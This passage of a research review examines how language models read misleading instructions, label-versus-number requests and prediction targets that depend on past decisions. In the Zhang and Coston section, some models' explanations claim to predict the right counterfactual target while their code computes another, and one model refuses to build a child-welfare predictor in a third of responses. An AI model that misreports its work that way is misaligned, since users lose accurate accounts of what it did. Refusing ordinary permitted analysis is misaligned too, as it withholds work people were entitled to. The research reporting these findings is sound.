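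When the instruction was an irrelevant remark about Middle English, however, people scored 0.79 on inference, about the same as the models. Webson and Pavlick had found it difficult to imagine that people could do this, though people did it here on easier pairs. People's scores also varied less across irrelevant remarks than the models' did.

The set-up probably made inference a natural choice. The instructions page said that each paragraph contained a yes/no question, and the punctuation of the irrelevant templates made the second sentence look like one. The empty templates lacked this punctuation, and people did worse with them than with good instructions. Webson and colleagues gave the two GPT models a similar hint in a standing instruction that mentioned a yes/no question.

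The controls support the claim that people followed misleading instructions on purpose. Of the 504 participants, 384 got both inference controls right, and their results were much like everyone else's. Their low inference scores under misleading instructions were therefore not due to an inability to do inference.

But only 238 participants got both misleading controls right, even though these included tasks as simple as recognizing French. Those participants had also followed misleading instructions more strictly on the test item. People strongly tended to follow the instructions, but there were many exceptions.

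Some participants may have learned from earlier paid studies to expect an inference task. In one pilot, 29 people with no experience of language research followed misleading instructions more closely than 67 people not screened for experience. The main study did not screen participants either, so it may understate the difference between models and people new to such tasks.

### People who got feedback

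Most of the 2021 evidence came from models that were given solved examples, while the main human study gave people none. Webson and colleagues therefore ran a small pilot in which undergraduates each answered 32 items with the same instruction. After every answer, some of them were told whether it was correct for the inference task.

The students given an irrelevant remark did almost as well as the one given a good instruction, whether or not they got feedback. A student who was asked about paraphrases and got no feedback looked for paraphrases and scored much lower on inference. Another student with the same instruction got feedback and soon switched to inference. This student reported discovering that the second sentence did not need to cover all the major details of the first, which is one way inference differs from paraphrase.

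The question about grammar was harder to reinterpret. One student who received feedback stayed confused and scored low. Another concluded that the question was really "Is this statement true based on the context given in the paragraph".

Some students who got no feedback also stopped answering the literal question. They noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical and began to count a sentence as correct only if it was also accurate. They seem to have reasoned that nobody would ask the same question 32 times if the answer was always "yes".

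The pilot had only eight students in the feedback condition, too few to estimate how common any of these reactions are. Still, it shows that people can score highly under a misleading instruction once they have feedback. A few-shot model that does the same is not clearly behaving differently from a person, which weakens the part of the original argument that relies on few-shot scores.

The pilot also gives limited support to a charitable account of T0++, in which the model did inference when asked about grammar because the user was more likely to want inference. The students reinterpreted the question only after seeing many items, and most people who saw a single item answered the question as written. T0++ did inference on the first item, with no evidence that the question was a mistake.

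### What is left of the argument

The first premise does not hold for irrelevant instructions, because people do inference under them about as well as the models do. It holds for misleading instructions when there are no examples. It also holds for empty instructions, but most models did worse without an instruction too, so that comparison shows no difference between models and people.

A narrower argument about particular models still holds. T0++ and Flan-T5 often answered a question other than the one in the prompt, in conditions where people usually did not. This is good evidence that these models did not use misleading instructions the way people do. That description fits GPT-4 less well, and the largest Qwen3.5 model now follows most misleading instructions.

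A model that doesn't follow an instruction may still understand it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the knowledge behind an ability, and performance, the observable behaviour. A student can do well on an exam by cheating, or panic and do badly despite knowing the material. Similarly, a model might process the question about grammar correctly and still give the answer to a more familiar task. Yes/no answers can't distinguish this from a failure to interpret the question.

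The comparison with people must also be fair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks in experiments where models get none. Webson and colleagues avoided most of this problem by putting the test item first, before any practice. But they gave people a page of general instructions, while T0++ and Flan-T5 apparently got only the item.

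People's answers also vary with the wording of a prompt, so they are not a fixed standard for comparison. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five models the same prompt variations for rating offensiveness and classifying emotions. Both groups changed their answers when the labels or their format changed. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than they affected models. Because these judgements are subjective, the study measured how much the answers shifted, not whether they got worse.

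### Whether instruction tuning teaches models to use instructions

The behaviour of T0++ raises the question of what models learn from instruction tuning. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied this by removing information from the instructions during training. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of T5 on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others.

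In one experiment, Kung and Peng reduced each task's definition to the list of permitted answers. For example, one task is to answer "Yes" if a sentence explicitly answers a given question and "No" otherwise. They replaced this definition with "Label: Yes. Label: No." For tasks that require free text, they removed the definition.

Models trained and tested with these simplified definitions did almost as well as models with the full ones. The result was similar for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which got 59.2% of classification questions right with full definitions and 56.6% with simplified ones.

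This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models did not use the definitions, because the prompts also contained two solved examples from which a model could have worked out the task. The experiment shows that a definition adds little once examples are present, which is close to what Webson and Pavlick found in their few-shot tests.

In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the full definition and gave a single example with a wrong answer. With up to 50 training items per task, models trained on wrong examples did about as well as models trained on correct ones. With 200 or more, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

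Wrong examples had done little harm in training, but they lowered scores when they appeared in the test prompts, so the trained models did use the content of examples. The largest losses were mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the definition alone may not make the relation clear.

The study's best-known result compares T5 with a program that is given only the permitted labels and picks one at random. On the classification tasks, this program got 42.6% right. T5 got 12.8% before instruction tuning and 43% after tuning on one item per task. The match between the two holds only for models with very little training. With 200 items per task, T5 reached 52%, about nine points more than the random program. Random guessing among the permitted labels would account for 30 of the 39 points T5 gained in total.

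The share of answers that were permitted labels helps to explain these scores. The last column below divides the share of right answers by the share of permitted ones:

| System | Permitted labels (%) | Right answers (%) | Right among permitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 27.1 | 12.8 | 47 |
| T5, one training item per task | 97 | 43 | 44 |
| T5, ten training items per task | 96.2 | 44.3 | 46 |
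| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 53 |
| Random guessing among labels | 100 | 42.6 | 43 |

The first training examples raised compliance from 27% to 97% but did not raise the share of scorable answers that were right. This supports Kung and Peng's view that early gains come from learning the form of the answer. The last column is only a rough guide, because a model may give permitted labels mainly on tasks with few options, where guesses are more often right.

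Unscorable answers can look like a lack of ability. T0, for example, scored about nine points below random guessing because more than a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, its score rose to 51.3%, about nine points above guessing. The score of the T5 model trained on ten items per task rose less under the same restriction, from 44.3% to 47.1%.

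Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 varied instructions. When the test prompts used simplified definitions, its score for overlap with the expected text fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-text tasks, while its accuracy on classification tasks fell only slightly, from 45.1% to 41.7%. A definition seems to matter more when the prompt has no list of labels to show what kind of answer the user wants.

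Their results leave open, as they note, whether a model could use instructions before any instruction tuning. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found evidence that it can. They trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses without showing it the instructions they answered. They then gave it new instructions and had a language model compare its answers with those of a normally instruction-tuned version. The model trained on responses alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while Llama-2-7B without this training won 2.4%.

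Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether the model already connected instructions with suitable responses before instruction tuning. It gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after tuning. Llama-2's original training data may have included instructions with responses, but OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, gave similar results.

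If a model can already use instructions, removing their content from the later training, as Kung and Peng did, may do little damage. Their experiments therefore don't rule out that a model insensitive to definitions during training still depends on them in use.

Training with real instructions does have some benefit. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained four newer models on responses alone, and people rated most of the models' answers acceptable. But on instructions with several requirements, Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 69% of the requirements after training on responses alone and 77% after training on instructions paired with responses. Pairing seems to help models follow the details of a request more than it helps them recognize its general purpose.

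### What a high or low accuracy means

When an instruction is misleading, answers are still graded against the intended task, so following the instruction lowers measured accuracy. People scored 0 on the question about sameness of meaning because they did the stated task perfectly.

A low score under a misleading instruction can come from obedience or from a lack of skill. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 95.0% on the reading test with the ordinary instruction, so its very low score when asked for a wrong option shows obedience. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only 5.9% of one set of arithmetic problems when asked for the ordinary answer. When told to double that answer, it gave the ordinary one 3.7% of the time, which is little evidence of obedience because it rarely found the ordinary answer anyway.

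Looking only at problems the model can solve removes much of this ambiguity, but a model that stops giving the ordinary answer may not be giving the doubled one either. The safest method is to score every answer against both tasks. One score is enough for yes/no questions where the two tasks have opposite right answers, because an answer that is wrong for one task is right for the other.

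## When a request for a label is answered as a request for a number

"Is this review positive or negative?" and "How positive is this review?" are both about the sentiment of the same review, but the first is a classification task because its answer is a label, while the second is a regression task because its answer is a position on a scale.

People who want labels can easily ask for a number without noticing. "How positive is this review: negative, neutral or positive?" starts like a request for an amount but ends with a list of classes. Number codes can also be ambiguous. If 0 stands for negative, 1 for neutral and 2 for positive, a reply of "1" may mean that the review expresses no opinion, or that it lies halfway between praise and complaint. A review that praises the acting and criticizes the plot fits only the second description.

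### Scoring numbers as labels, and labels as numbers

When a model gives a number and the answer key contains labels, someone has to convert the number into a label, usually with a threshold. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) compares two ways of deciding whether an excerpt belongs to a theme. In one, the model answers "Yes" or "No". In the other, it rates relevance from 1 to 10, and every rating above a threshold counts as "yes". For each theme, the researchers chose the threshold that agreed best with the human answers. Their figures therefore show what a user can achieve with a tuned threshold, and an untuned one could do much worse.

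The opposite conversion, treating label codes as numbers, is a mistake when the codes have no order. Suppose nine news topics have the codes 1 to 9. Under squared error, confusing topic 1 with topic 9 gives an error 64 times as large as confusing it with topic 2, although the numbering is arbitrary.

### How a well-informed model can score 10%

Suppose that negative, neutral and positive have the codes 0, 1 and 2. For every review in a dataset, the probabilities of the three labels are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and the model knows this. If it must give a number $c$, its expected squared error is

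$$E[(y-c)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(y) + (\mu - c)^2,$$

where $y$ is the true code, $\mu$ is its mean and $\operatorname{Var}(y)$ is its variance, or spread around the mean. Only the second term depends on the answer, and it is zero when $c = \mu$. The best number is therefore the mean, which is $0.45 \times 0 + 0.10 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 2 = 1.0$.

A program that converts 1.0 back into a label gets "neutral". This table compares the three answers a model could give every time:

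| Constant answer | Share right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (0) | 45% | 1.9 |
| Neutral (1) | 10% | 0.9 |
| Positive (2) | 45% | 1.9 |

When a model treats the prompt as a regression task, its best answer is the worst possible label for these reviews. It scores 10%, far below the 45% from always answering "negative" and the 33% expected from random guessing. The model's probabilities are exactly right, so the low score doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge, and no method could score above 45% on these reviews.

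The loss also depends on the order of the codes. If negative is 0, positive is 1 and neutral is 2, the mean is 0.65, which rounds to 1, the code for "positive". That answer is right 45% of the time.

This failure occurs on items where both ends of the scale are likely and the middle is not. With only two labels, coded 0 and 1, the mean is the probability of the second label, so rounding it gives the more probable one. With three labels, the conversion does no harm when the model is fairly sure. For example, if the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the mean is 0.15, which rounds to "negative".

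### How models choose a number

The example describes an ideal forecaster, but language models usually write one answer, often the one to which they assign the highest probability. This suits labels better than numbers. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the best answer for each way of scoring: the most probable answer for accuracy, the mean for squared error, and the median for absolute error (the distance between the prediction and the truth).

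In one example, a model reads a product review and assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. Five is the most probable rating, but its expected distance from the true rating is 1.8 stars, compared with 1.4 for the median, three stars. A model that writes its most probable rating is therefore treating the stars as unrelated labels.

To correct this, Lukasik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and took their mean or median. On a test of rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, the root mean squared error fell from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest PaLM-2 model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. A small FLAN-T5 model improved much more, from 2.102 to 1.508. The gains shrank as models grew, partly because larger models sometimes put most of their probability on one answer.

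Averaging does not fix problems that come from training. *TRACT* (2025), which proposes a way to train models as graders, notes that ordinary training is poorly suited to numbers because it rewards a model only for the probability it puts on the exact right answer. A near miss therefore earns no more credit than a guess that is far off.

Social scientists have the same problem when they ask models to rate texts. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that models' ratings cluster on a few numbers. Direct ratings worked as well as comparisons between pairs of texts, but only after the researchers averaged the permitted numbers, weighting each by its probability. If the user had wanted a label, the same averaging would have produced the 10% score in the example above.

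Models can do regression well when the prompt makes the task plain. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models 50 solved examples of numbers only, with generic names such as "Feature 1" and "Output", and asked for the next output. On a problem in which one of three inputs mattered, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, the standard statistical method for such data. On all the straight-line problems, the language models they charted did better than a baseline that always predicts the average.

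These results suggest that a "how" question doesn't necessarily make a model act as a regressor. In the example with three labels, a model that writes its most probable answer would choose 0 or 2 even if the user had asked for a number. The result would be 1 only if the wording made 1 the most probable answer, or if the user's software averaged the model's answers.

### What asking for scores cost in 2023

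An older experiment measured how much accuracy models lose when researchers ask for a number instead of a label. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B, all available by June 2023. On four tasks, the models decided whether a comment is toxic, how positive or negative a film review is, how a tweet responds to a rumour, and how a headline frames the news.

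The 16 prompt designs combined four choices: whether to define the labels, whether to ask for a label or for scores, whether to ask for an explanation, and whether the prompt was long or concise. The sentiment task had no definitions, so it had only eight designs. The models produced 362,928 annotations in total.

A request for scores was a request for a probability for each label. This table gives ChatGPT's results in percent, averaged over the other choices. The baseline, which always gives the most common label, is calculated from the class counts in the paper's appendix.

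| Task | Number of labels | Baseline | Accuracy, labels | Accuracy, scores | Compliance, labels | Compliance, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 82.9 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Sentiment | 5 | 28.6 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Rumour stance | 4 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 53.4 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| News frames | 9 | 29.2 | 67.5 | 53.3 | 99.9 | 88.4 |

Asking for scores instead of labels lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on every task, by between 5 and 16 points. On toxicity and rumour stance, it was less accurate in both formats than a baseline that always gives the same answer. A baseline that always answers "not toxic" finds no toxic comments, so ChatGPT might still have been more useful, but we can't tell from its accuracy. PaLM 2 beat the toxicity baseline when asked for labels (85.1%) but not when asked for scores (78.8%).

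Atreja and colleagues calculated accuracy from the readable answers only, so their figures understate the harm of asking for scores. If ChatGPT's unreadable answers on news frames count as wrong, its accuracy with scores drops from 53% to about 47%. Asking for scores affected Falcon-7B far more, reducing its compliance from 83% to 41% on sentiment, from 72% to 17% on rumour stance and from 83% to 19% on news frames. Models often gave every label the same score, or scores that added up to more than one.

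PaLM 2's compliance on sentiment was 77% when it was asked for a label and 93% when it was asked for scores. When asked for a label, it sometimes wrote "negative", which was not on the list, instead of "very negative" or "somewhat negative". Asking it to score the listed labels made this less likely.

The clear exception was Falcon-7B, whose accuracy on toxicity rose from 17.7% with labels to 37.7% with scores. Calling every comment toxic would have scored 17.1%, and Falcon-7B was apparently doing nearly that when asked for a label. It did so less when asked for a score, but its accuracy was still less than half the baseline. Its accuracy also rose, by less than a point, on rumour stance and news frames, so the paper's statement that scores lowered accuracy in every other case is slightly too strong.

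The prompts explicitly asked for scores, so these figures measure how much the format hurt performance, not the effect of misreading the request. Each score was the probability of a label rather than a position on a scale, so 0.8 for "very positive" expressed confidence in that label, not how positive the review was.

A surplus of "neutral" answers is weak evidence that a model has switched to regression, because a request for an explanation can evidently push answers towards the middle as well. In the same experiment, ChatGPT called 54.4% of the film reviews neutral when the prompt asked for an explanation and 19.7% when it did not. Human raters had called 17.6% neutral.

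### The same judgement in different formats

Newer models also change their judgements when the answer format changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a small test in which three OpenAI models judged whether one business model was better than another. Each model answered 20 times in each of three formats: yes or no, a five-point scale, and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always said "No", yet its answers on both scales leaned towards yes. The newer o4-mini was fairly consistent. The test used only one proposition, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often it does.

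*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models generally gave more negative judgements in a two-way choice than on a continuous scale, including more "No" answers and more negative sentiment labels. People tend to err towards "Yes", so the models were not just reproducing a human bias. Because of the models' negative bias, splitting the scale at its midpoint would not recover the labels the same models give when asked for them directly.

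*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. Five current models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rated political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in whether they allowed fractions, in length, and in whether they included negative numbers. The paper converts every rating to a position between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal thirds, called low, middle and high.

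One of their comparisons is close to a test of labels against numbers. On a three-point scale restricted to whole numbers, a model can only answer −1, 0 or 1, which are in effect three labels. Allowing fractions turns the prompt into a request for a number. This change moved ratings by an average of 0.146, and between 18% and 20% of texts moved to a different third. The figure may include random variation, because the models sampled their answers and the measure doesn't subtract the changes that repeating the same prompt would cause.

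Toxicity ratings were much more sensitive to changes in the scale than ratings of the other two qualities. Depending on which feature of the scale changed, 29% to 40% of comments moved to a different third, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. This may be because toxicity runs from none to a lot, and the models seemed to use zero for "not toxic" even when the scale ran from −5 to 5. Zero is a natural midpoint for sentiment, which runs between two opposites.

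Suppose a model reads such a scale this way and rates a mildly toxic comment 2. On a scale from −5 to 5, that is seven tenths of the way up, so the comment falls in the high third. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model might rate the same comment 4, which falls in the middle third. The model's assessment of the comment may be the same both times, but it has answered a different question from the one the researcher scores.

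Jo and colleagues also tested whether vague criteria caused the instability. They included a detailed rubric in half of the prompts, but it made the ratings almost no steadier. This suggests that the instability arises when models turn a judgement into a number, rather than from uncertainty about what "toxic" means. However, more step-by-step reasoning reduced the instability slightly in the three open models.

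### When a request for a rate gets a statement of policy

A prompt can ask for a number and get what amounts to a yes or no. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour. In one case, a user disputes a correct answer, and the model must say, as a percentage, in how many of 100 such situations it would switch to the answer the user suggests. The researchers then asked the same question about "a typical capable AI assistant" instead of "you".

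Six models answered both versions for eight kinds of behaviour. Exactly 0 was the answer 72% of the time when the question was about "you", compared with 49% when it was about a generic assistant. Both versions addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation. Rewriting that description in the third person gave similar figures, 75% and 54%, so changing the subject of the final question was enough to change the answers.

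In a second experiment, the models saw the actual test questions. In 27% of the paired answers, the model predicted exactly 0 for itself and something higher for a generic assistant. The reverse happened in 3%. Blandfort and Pawar read the replies that changed most and concluded that the models answered questions about "you" with a statement of policy and questions about a generic assistant with an estimate of frequency. In one kind of reply, the model wrote "I would not" and gave 0. For the generic assistant, the same model reasoned that systems trained on human feedback weigh a user's confidence heavily, and it predicted 100.

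If that interpretation is right, the model treated a request for a rate as a yes/no question and wrote "no" as a zero. But a bias in the model's own favor would also produce zeros. Across six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for a generic assistant. On a knowledge test, where a high rate is good, their predictions for themselves were 7 points higher. The quoted replies support the policy interpretation, but they are selected examples, and the counts of zeros fit both explanations.

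Better wording can get the right kind of answer from a model that still predicts the value poorly. The frequency answers were not reliably more accurate. With descriptions addressed to "you", the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.11 for the question about the model itself and 0.19 for the generic question. With third-person descriptions, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.06. In other trials, prompts that pushed models to give fewer zeros made the predictions track behaviour less well.

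### Evidence for an unrequested switch

The evidence that wording alone causes a model to switch from classification to regression is indirect, because no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated an unrequested switch. The prompts in the experiments on formats explicitly requested numbers, and Blandfort and Pawar's result is in the opposite direction.

*Large Language Models for Automated Cross-Domain Machine Learning Task Type Identification* (2026) tests whether models can tell which type of task a dataset calls for, such as predicting a label or predicting a number. Not all requests name the quantity to predict, and even those that do can leave the type unclear, since a star rating can serve as a label or a number. A wrong choice can lead to an unsuitable method and score. On tables of data, language models did better than the fixed rules in existing software for automated machine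 learning. But the models had to name the task type, so the test doesn't show whether they would slip from one type to the other while doing the task.

*Mockingbird* (Jia, Obinata and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that looks like such a slip. In its system, a programmer declares a function without writing its code, and a language model acts as the function. The model must write its reasoning in one field before giving its result in another. When predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, a small model wrote "The passenger survived." and then gave the possibility of survival as 0.

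The model may have used 0 as a code for the wrong class, given it as a probability, or produced it independently of its reasoning. Jia and colleagues class the case as an inconsistency between reasoning and decision, and the output doesn't support a more specific conclusion. Vacareanu and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in larger models, whose explanations of their numerical predictions were sometimes inconsistent with the numbers they gave.

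A direct test would keep the three sentiment labels and the answer format fixed and change only the question, from "Is this review negative, neutral or positive?" to "How positive is this review?" It would use reviews that some readers call negative and others call positive, but few call neutral. If the second wording made a model answer "neutral" more often on those reviews, but not on clearly negative or clearly positive reviews, the most likely explanation would be that the model had switched to regression.

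## When the request does not say which quantity to predict

A user can clearly ask for a number without specifying which one they need. Suppose a county wants a program that estimates how likely a child reported to its child-protection hotline is to be reported again within six months. Staff will use the estimate to decide which calls to investigate. The county has years of records, but it investigated some of the families in them and offered them services, which may have prevented further reports.

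The request could therefore mean the chance of another report if the county keeps deciding as it has in the past, or the chance if it does not investigate this call. Staff deciding whether to investigate need the second number. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models allow for this difference when they write prediction code. They call the problem decision dependency because the recorded outcomes depend on past decisions.

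### Two targets in the same records

Let $X$ be what staff know about a child when the call comes in, $T$ the past decision (1 for an investigation, 0 for none) and $Y$ the recorded outcome (1 for another report, 0 for none). A program trained on all the records estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, the average recorded outcome among children with the same $X$. The staff need $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, where $Y(0)$ is the outcome a child would have without an investigation. Nobody can observe $Y(0)$ for a child whose case the county investigated.

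Here is an invented example with 200 children:

| | Several earlier reports | No earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 90 | 10 |
| New report after an investigation | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| New report without an investigation | 6 of 10 (60%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| New report, all children | 15% | 19% |

A program that learns from all 200 records gives the first group a risk of 15% and the second 19%. The first group looks safer only because the county helped nearly everyone in it. Without an investigation, the risks are 60% and 20%. Staff who relied on the 15% and 19% figures would withdraw help from the children who need it most.

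The usual check on a predictor, which is to score it against the recorded outcomes, would not reveal the mistake because the records are of the wrong quantity. On that check, the predictions of 15% and 19% have a mean squared error of 0.14, lower than the 0.24 for 60% and 20%.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, found this reversal in over 30,000 calls to the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A program trained on all calls scored better on recorded outcomes than one trained only on calls that the county had not investigated. But if each program had selected half of the calls for investigation, the first would have missed nearly half of the children whom the county later placed outside their homes, while the second would have missed 27%. Placement reflects social workers' judgement, so it is only an indirect measure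 of the risk to a child if the county does not investigate.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case of the same error in medicine. A program meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma. Such patients had died less often because hospitals had given them intensive care.

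### Why training on untreated cases can work

In the example, the 100 children without an investigation give the right answers, 60% and 20%. The general argument has two steps:

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y(0) \mid X, T=0] = E[Y \mid X, T=0].$$

The first step requires conditional ignorability, which means that among children with the same $X$, those the county investigated and those it did not must have had the same average risk without an investigation. The second step requires consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of an uninvestigated child is $Y(0)$. One family's investigation must also not affect another family's outcome. Finally, there must be some uninvestigated children for every $X$ of interest, a condition called overlap. If the county had investigated all 100 children with several earlier reports, the records would contain no evidence about their risk without an investigation.

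Conditional ignorability is the most fragile of these assumptions, and we can't confirm it from the records. Suppose hotline staff heard something alarming in certain calls and investigated those, but never recorded what they heard. The uninvestigated children would then be the milder cases, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk for the children who were investigated.

Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular disease built on the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. The model predicts a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who takes blood-pressure medication and 8% for a woman who does not take it but is otherwise the same. Doctors had probably prescribed the medication to people with past high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. A model trained only on people who do not take the medication would also predict about 8%, but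 that is not the risk the first woman would face if she stopped taking hers.

Zhang and Coston also accepted two other methods, which need the same assumptions. One trains on all the children, with $T$ as an input, and sets $T$ to 0 when predicting. The other gives each uninvestigated child a weight of one divided by the probability of no investigation, and gives investigated children a weight of zero. In the example, one in ten children with several earlier reports was not investigated, so each uninvestigated child in that group counts ten times. Their six new reports then count as 60 among 100 children, or 60%.

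### What the models had to work out

Each prompt in Zhang and Coston's experiment described a dataset, explained its columns, showed ten rows and asked for Python code. The child-welfare records were synthetic and modelled on Allegheny County's. The healthcare task was to predict patients' costs, to help choose whom to enroll in a care-management program. The employment task was to predict earnings, to help choose whom to enroll in job training. In all three tasks, the intended target was the outcome without the intervention.

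The basic child-welfare prompt asked for a model to predict the column "re_referred", to help identify children at high risk and "inform future screening decisions". The column descriptions mentioned that investigated families were referred for counseling, home visits and other services. A careful reader could infer from this which quantity to predict, but the prompt never stated it.

A request to predict that column is literally a request for $E[Y \mid X]$, so code that estimates this expectation does the stated task but misses the intended one. T0++ did the reverse when it performed inference despite being asked about grammar.

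Six other versions of the prompt added guidance, from a plain description of the situation to the full method. Zhang and Coston sent each version 30 times per dataset to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September.

Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, scored the code and the explanation separately. Its code scores matched an author's for all 250 responses checked from the older models and for 104 of the 105 in the main check of the newer models. Nobody ran the code, so the scores measure only whether the method suits the target.

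### How much guidance was enough

This table gives the percentage of responses whose code used an accepted method:

| Guidance in the prompt | Older: child welfare | Older: healthcare | Older: employment | Newer: child welfare | Newer: healthcare | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| How decisions may affect outcomes, and how staff will use the predictions | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
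| The same, with the target in a few words | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Target in symbols, and the ignorability assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure: train on untreated cases | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The newer models could write suitable code, since a few sentences of context raised their success in healthcare from 2% to 99%. Without that context, they usually did not treat past decisions as a problem to solve.

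Zhang and Coston conclude that describing the practical setting seems to be enough for the newer models. But their context prompt also included strong hints that an analyst would know to write only after noticing the problem. They suggested that screening "may have protective effects", told the model it could use the decision column in training, and explained that the final program must not take that column as input.

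The models behind these averages also differed widely. With the context prompt for child welfare, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 used an accepted method in 89 of 90 responses, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano did so in 2 of 90. Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of the newer models' 34 successes in child welfare, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced none.

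GPT-5.6 Sol refused to build the unguided child-welfare predictor in 10 of 30 responses, citing concerns about ranking individual children, and GPT-5 refused once. Zhang and Coston excluded these refusals from the rates. Counting them as failures would not change the 0% in the table.

Without guidance, the employment task was much easier than the other two. Its data come from a job-training study that causal inference researchers have analyzed for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that models learned from that literature to separate treated from untreated people. But recognizing the source of the data is not enough to get the target right. The newer models named the source or related work in 26% of healthcare responses and only 1.6% of employment responses, yet without guidance they almost never predicted the healthcare target. The healthcare study is best known for a different lesson,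 that cost is a poor measure of need.

Missing the target also matters less in healthcare than the 2% suggests. If the assumptions hold, the gap between the two targets is

$$E[Y \mid X] - E[Y(0) \mid X] = \Pr(T=1 \mid X)\,\big(E[Y(1) \mid X] - E[Y(0) \mid X]\big),$$

where $Y(1)$ is the outcome with the intervention. Only about 0.9% of the patients were in the program. If it cut everyone's costs by \$5,000, the average gap would be about \$45. In the child-welfare data, about half of the cases led to an investigation, which lowered the average risk by 20 percentage points, so the gap is roughly 10 points.

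The right quantity to predict depends on the purpose of the prediction. A county that wants to forecast next year's call volume under unchanged policies needs $E[Y \mid X]$. A job-training program that wants to enroll the people who would gain most needs predictions both with and without training. The experiment therefore measures whether models infer one purpose, which the child-welfare prompt suggests fairly clearly.

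### What the explanations admitted

In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation said that past interventions distort the recorded outcomes, but the code did not correct for this. The figure was 40% in healthcare and 14% in employment. These percentages are less certain than the scores for code, because the automated judge and the author agreed less often about explanations.

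Many of these responses stated which quantity they predicted. A warning that the code did not estimate the outcome without an intervention appeared in 63 of the 86 responses in child welfare, 25 of the 60 in healthcare, and all 21 in employment. One employment response described its predictions as being for "the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment". A user who reads such a warning can ask for the outcome without an intervention instead.

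It is worse when a response claims to predict the right target but computes the wrong one. In one response, the code trained on all the children, but the text described the result as a ranking by the risk of another report "if a case were not screened in". Among the older models, such misleading claims appeared in 3.8% of responses without guidance and 8.1% with the three context prompts. Those prompts gave models wording for the right target, and some used it without changing their method. Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano made 129 of the 131 misleading claims under the context prompts. The newer models made two such claims in 1,350 responses.

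Some failures of this kind are closer to mistakes at the right task than to answers to a different one. Haiku 4.5 still failed in 12 of 30 child-welfare responses when the prompt stated the target and assumption in symbols, and it claimed success in all 12. Some failures in the experiment came from weighting the records in a way that kept the outcomes of treated people. The score for code doesn't distinguish this mistake from ignoring the problem.

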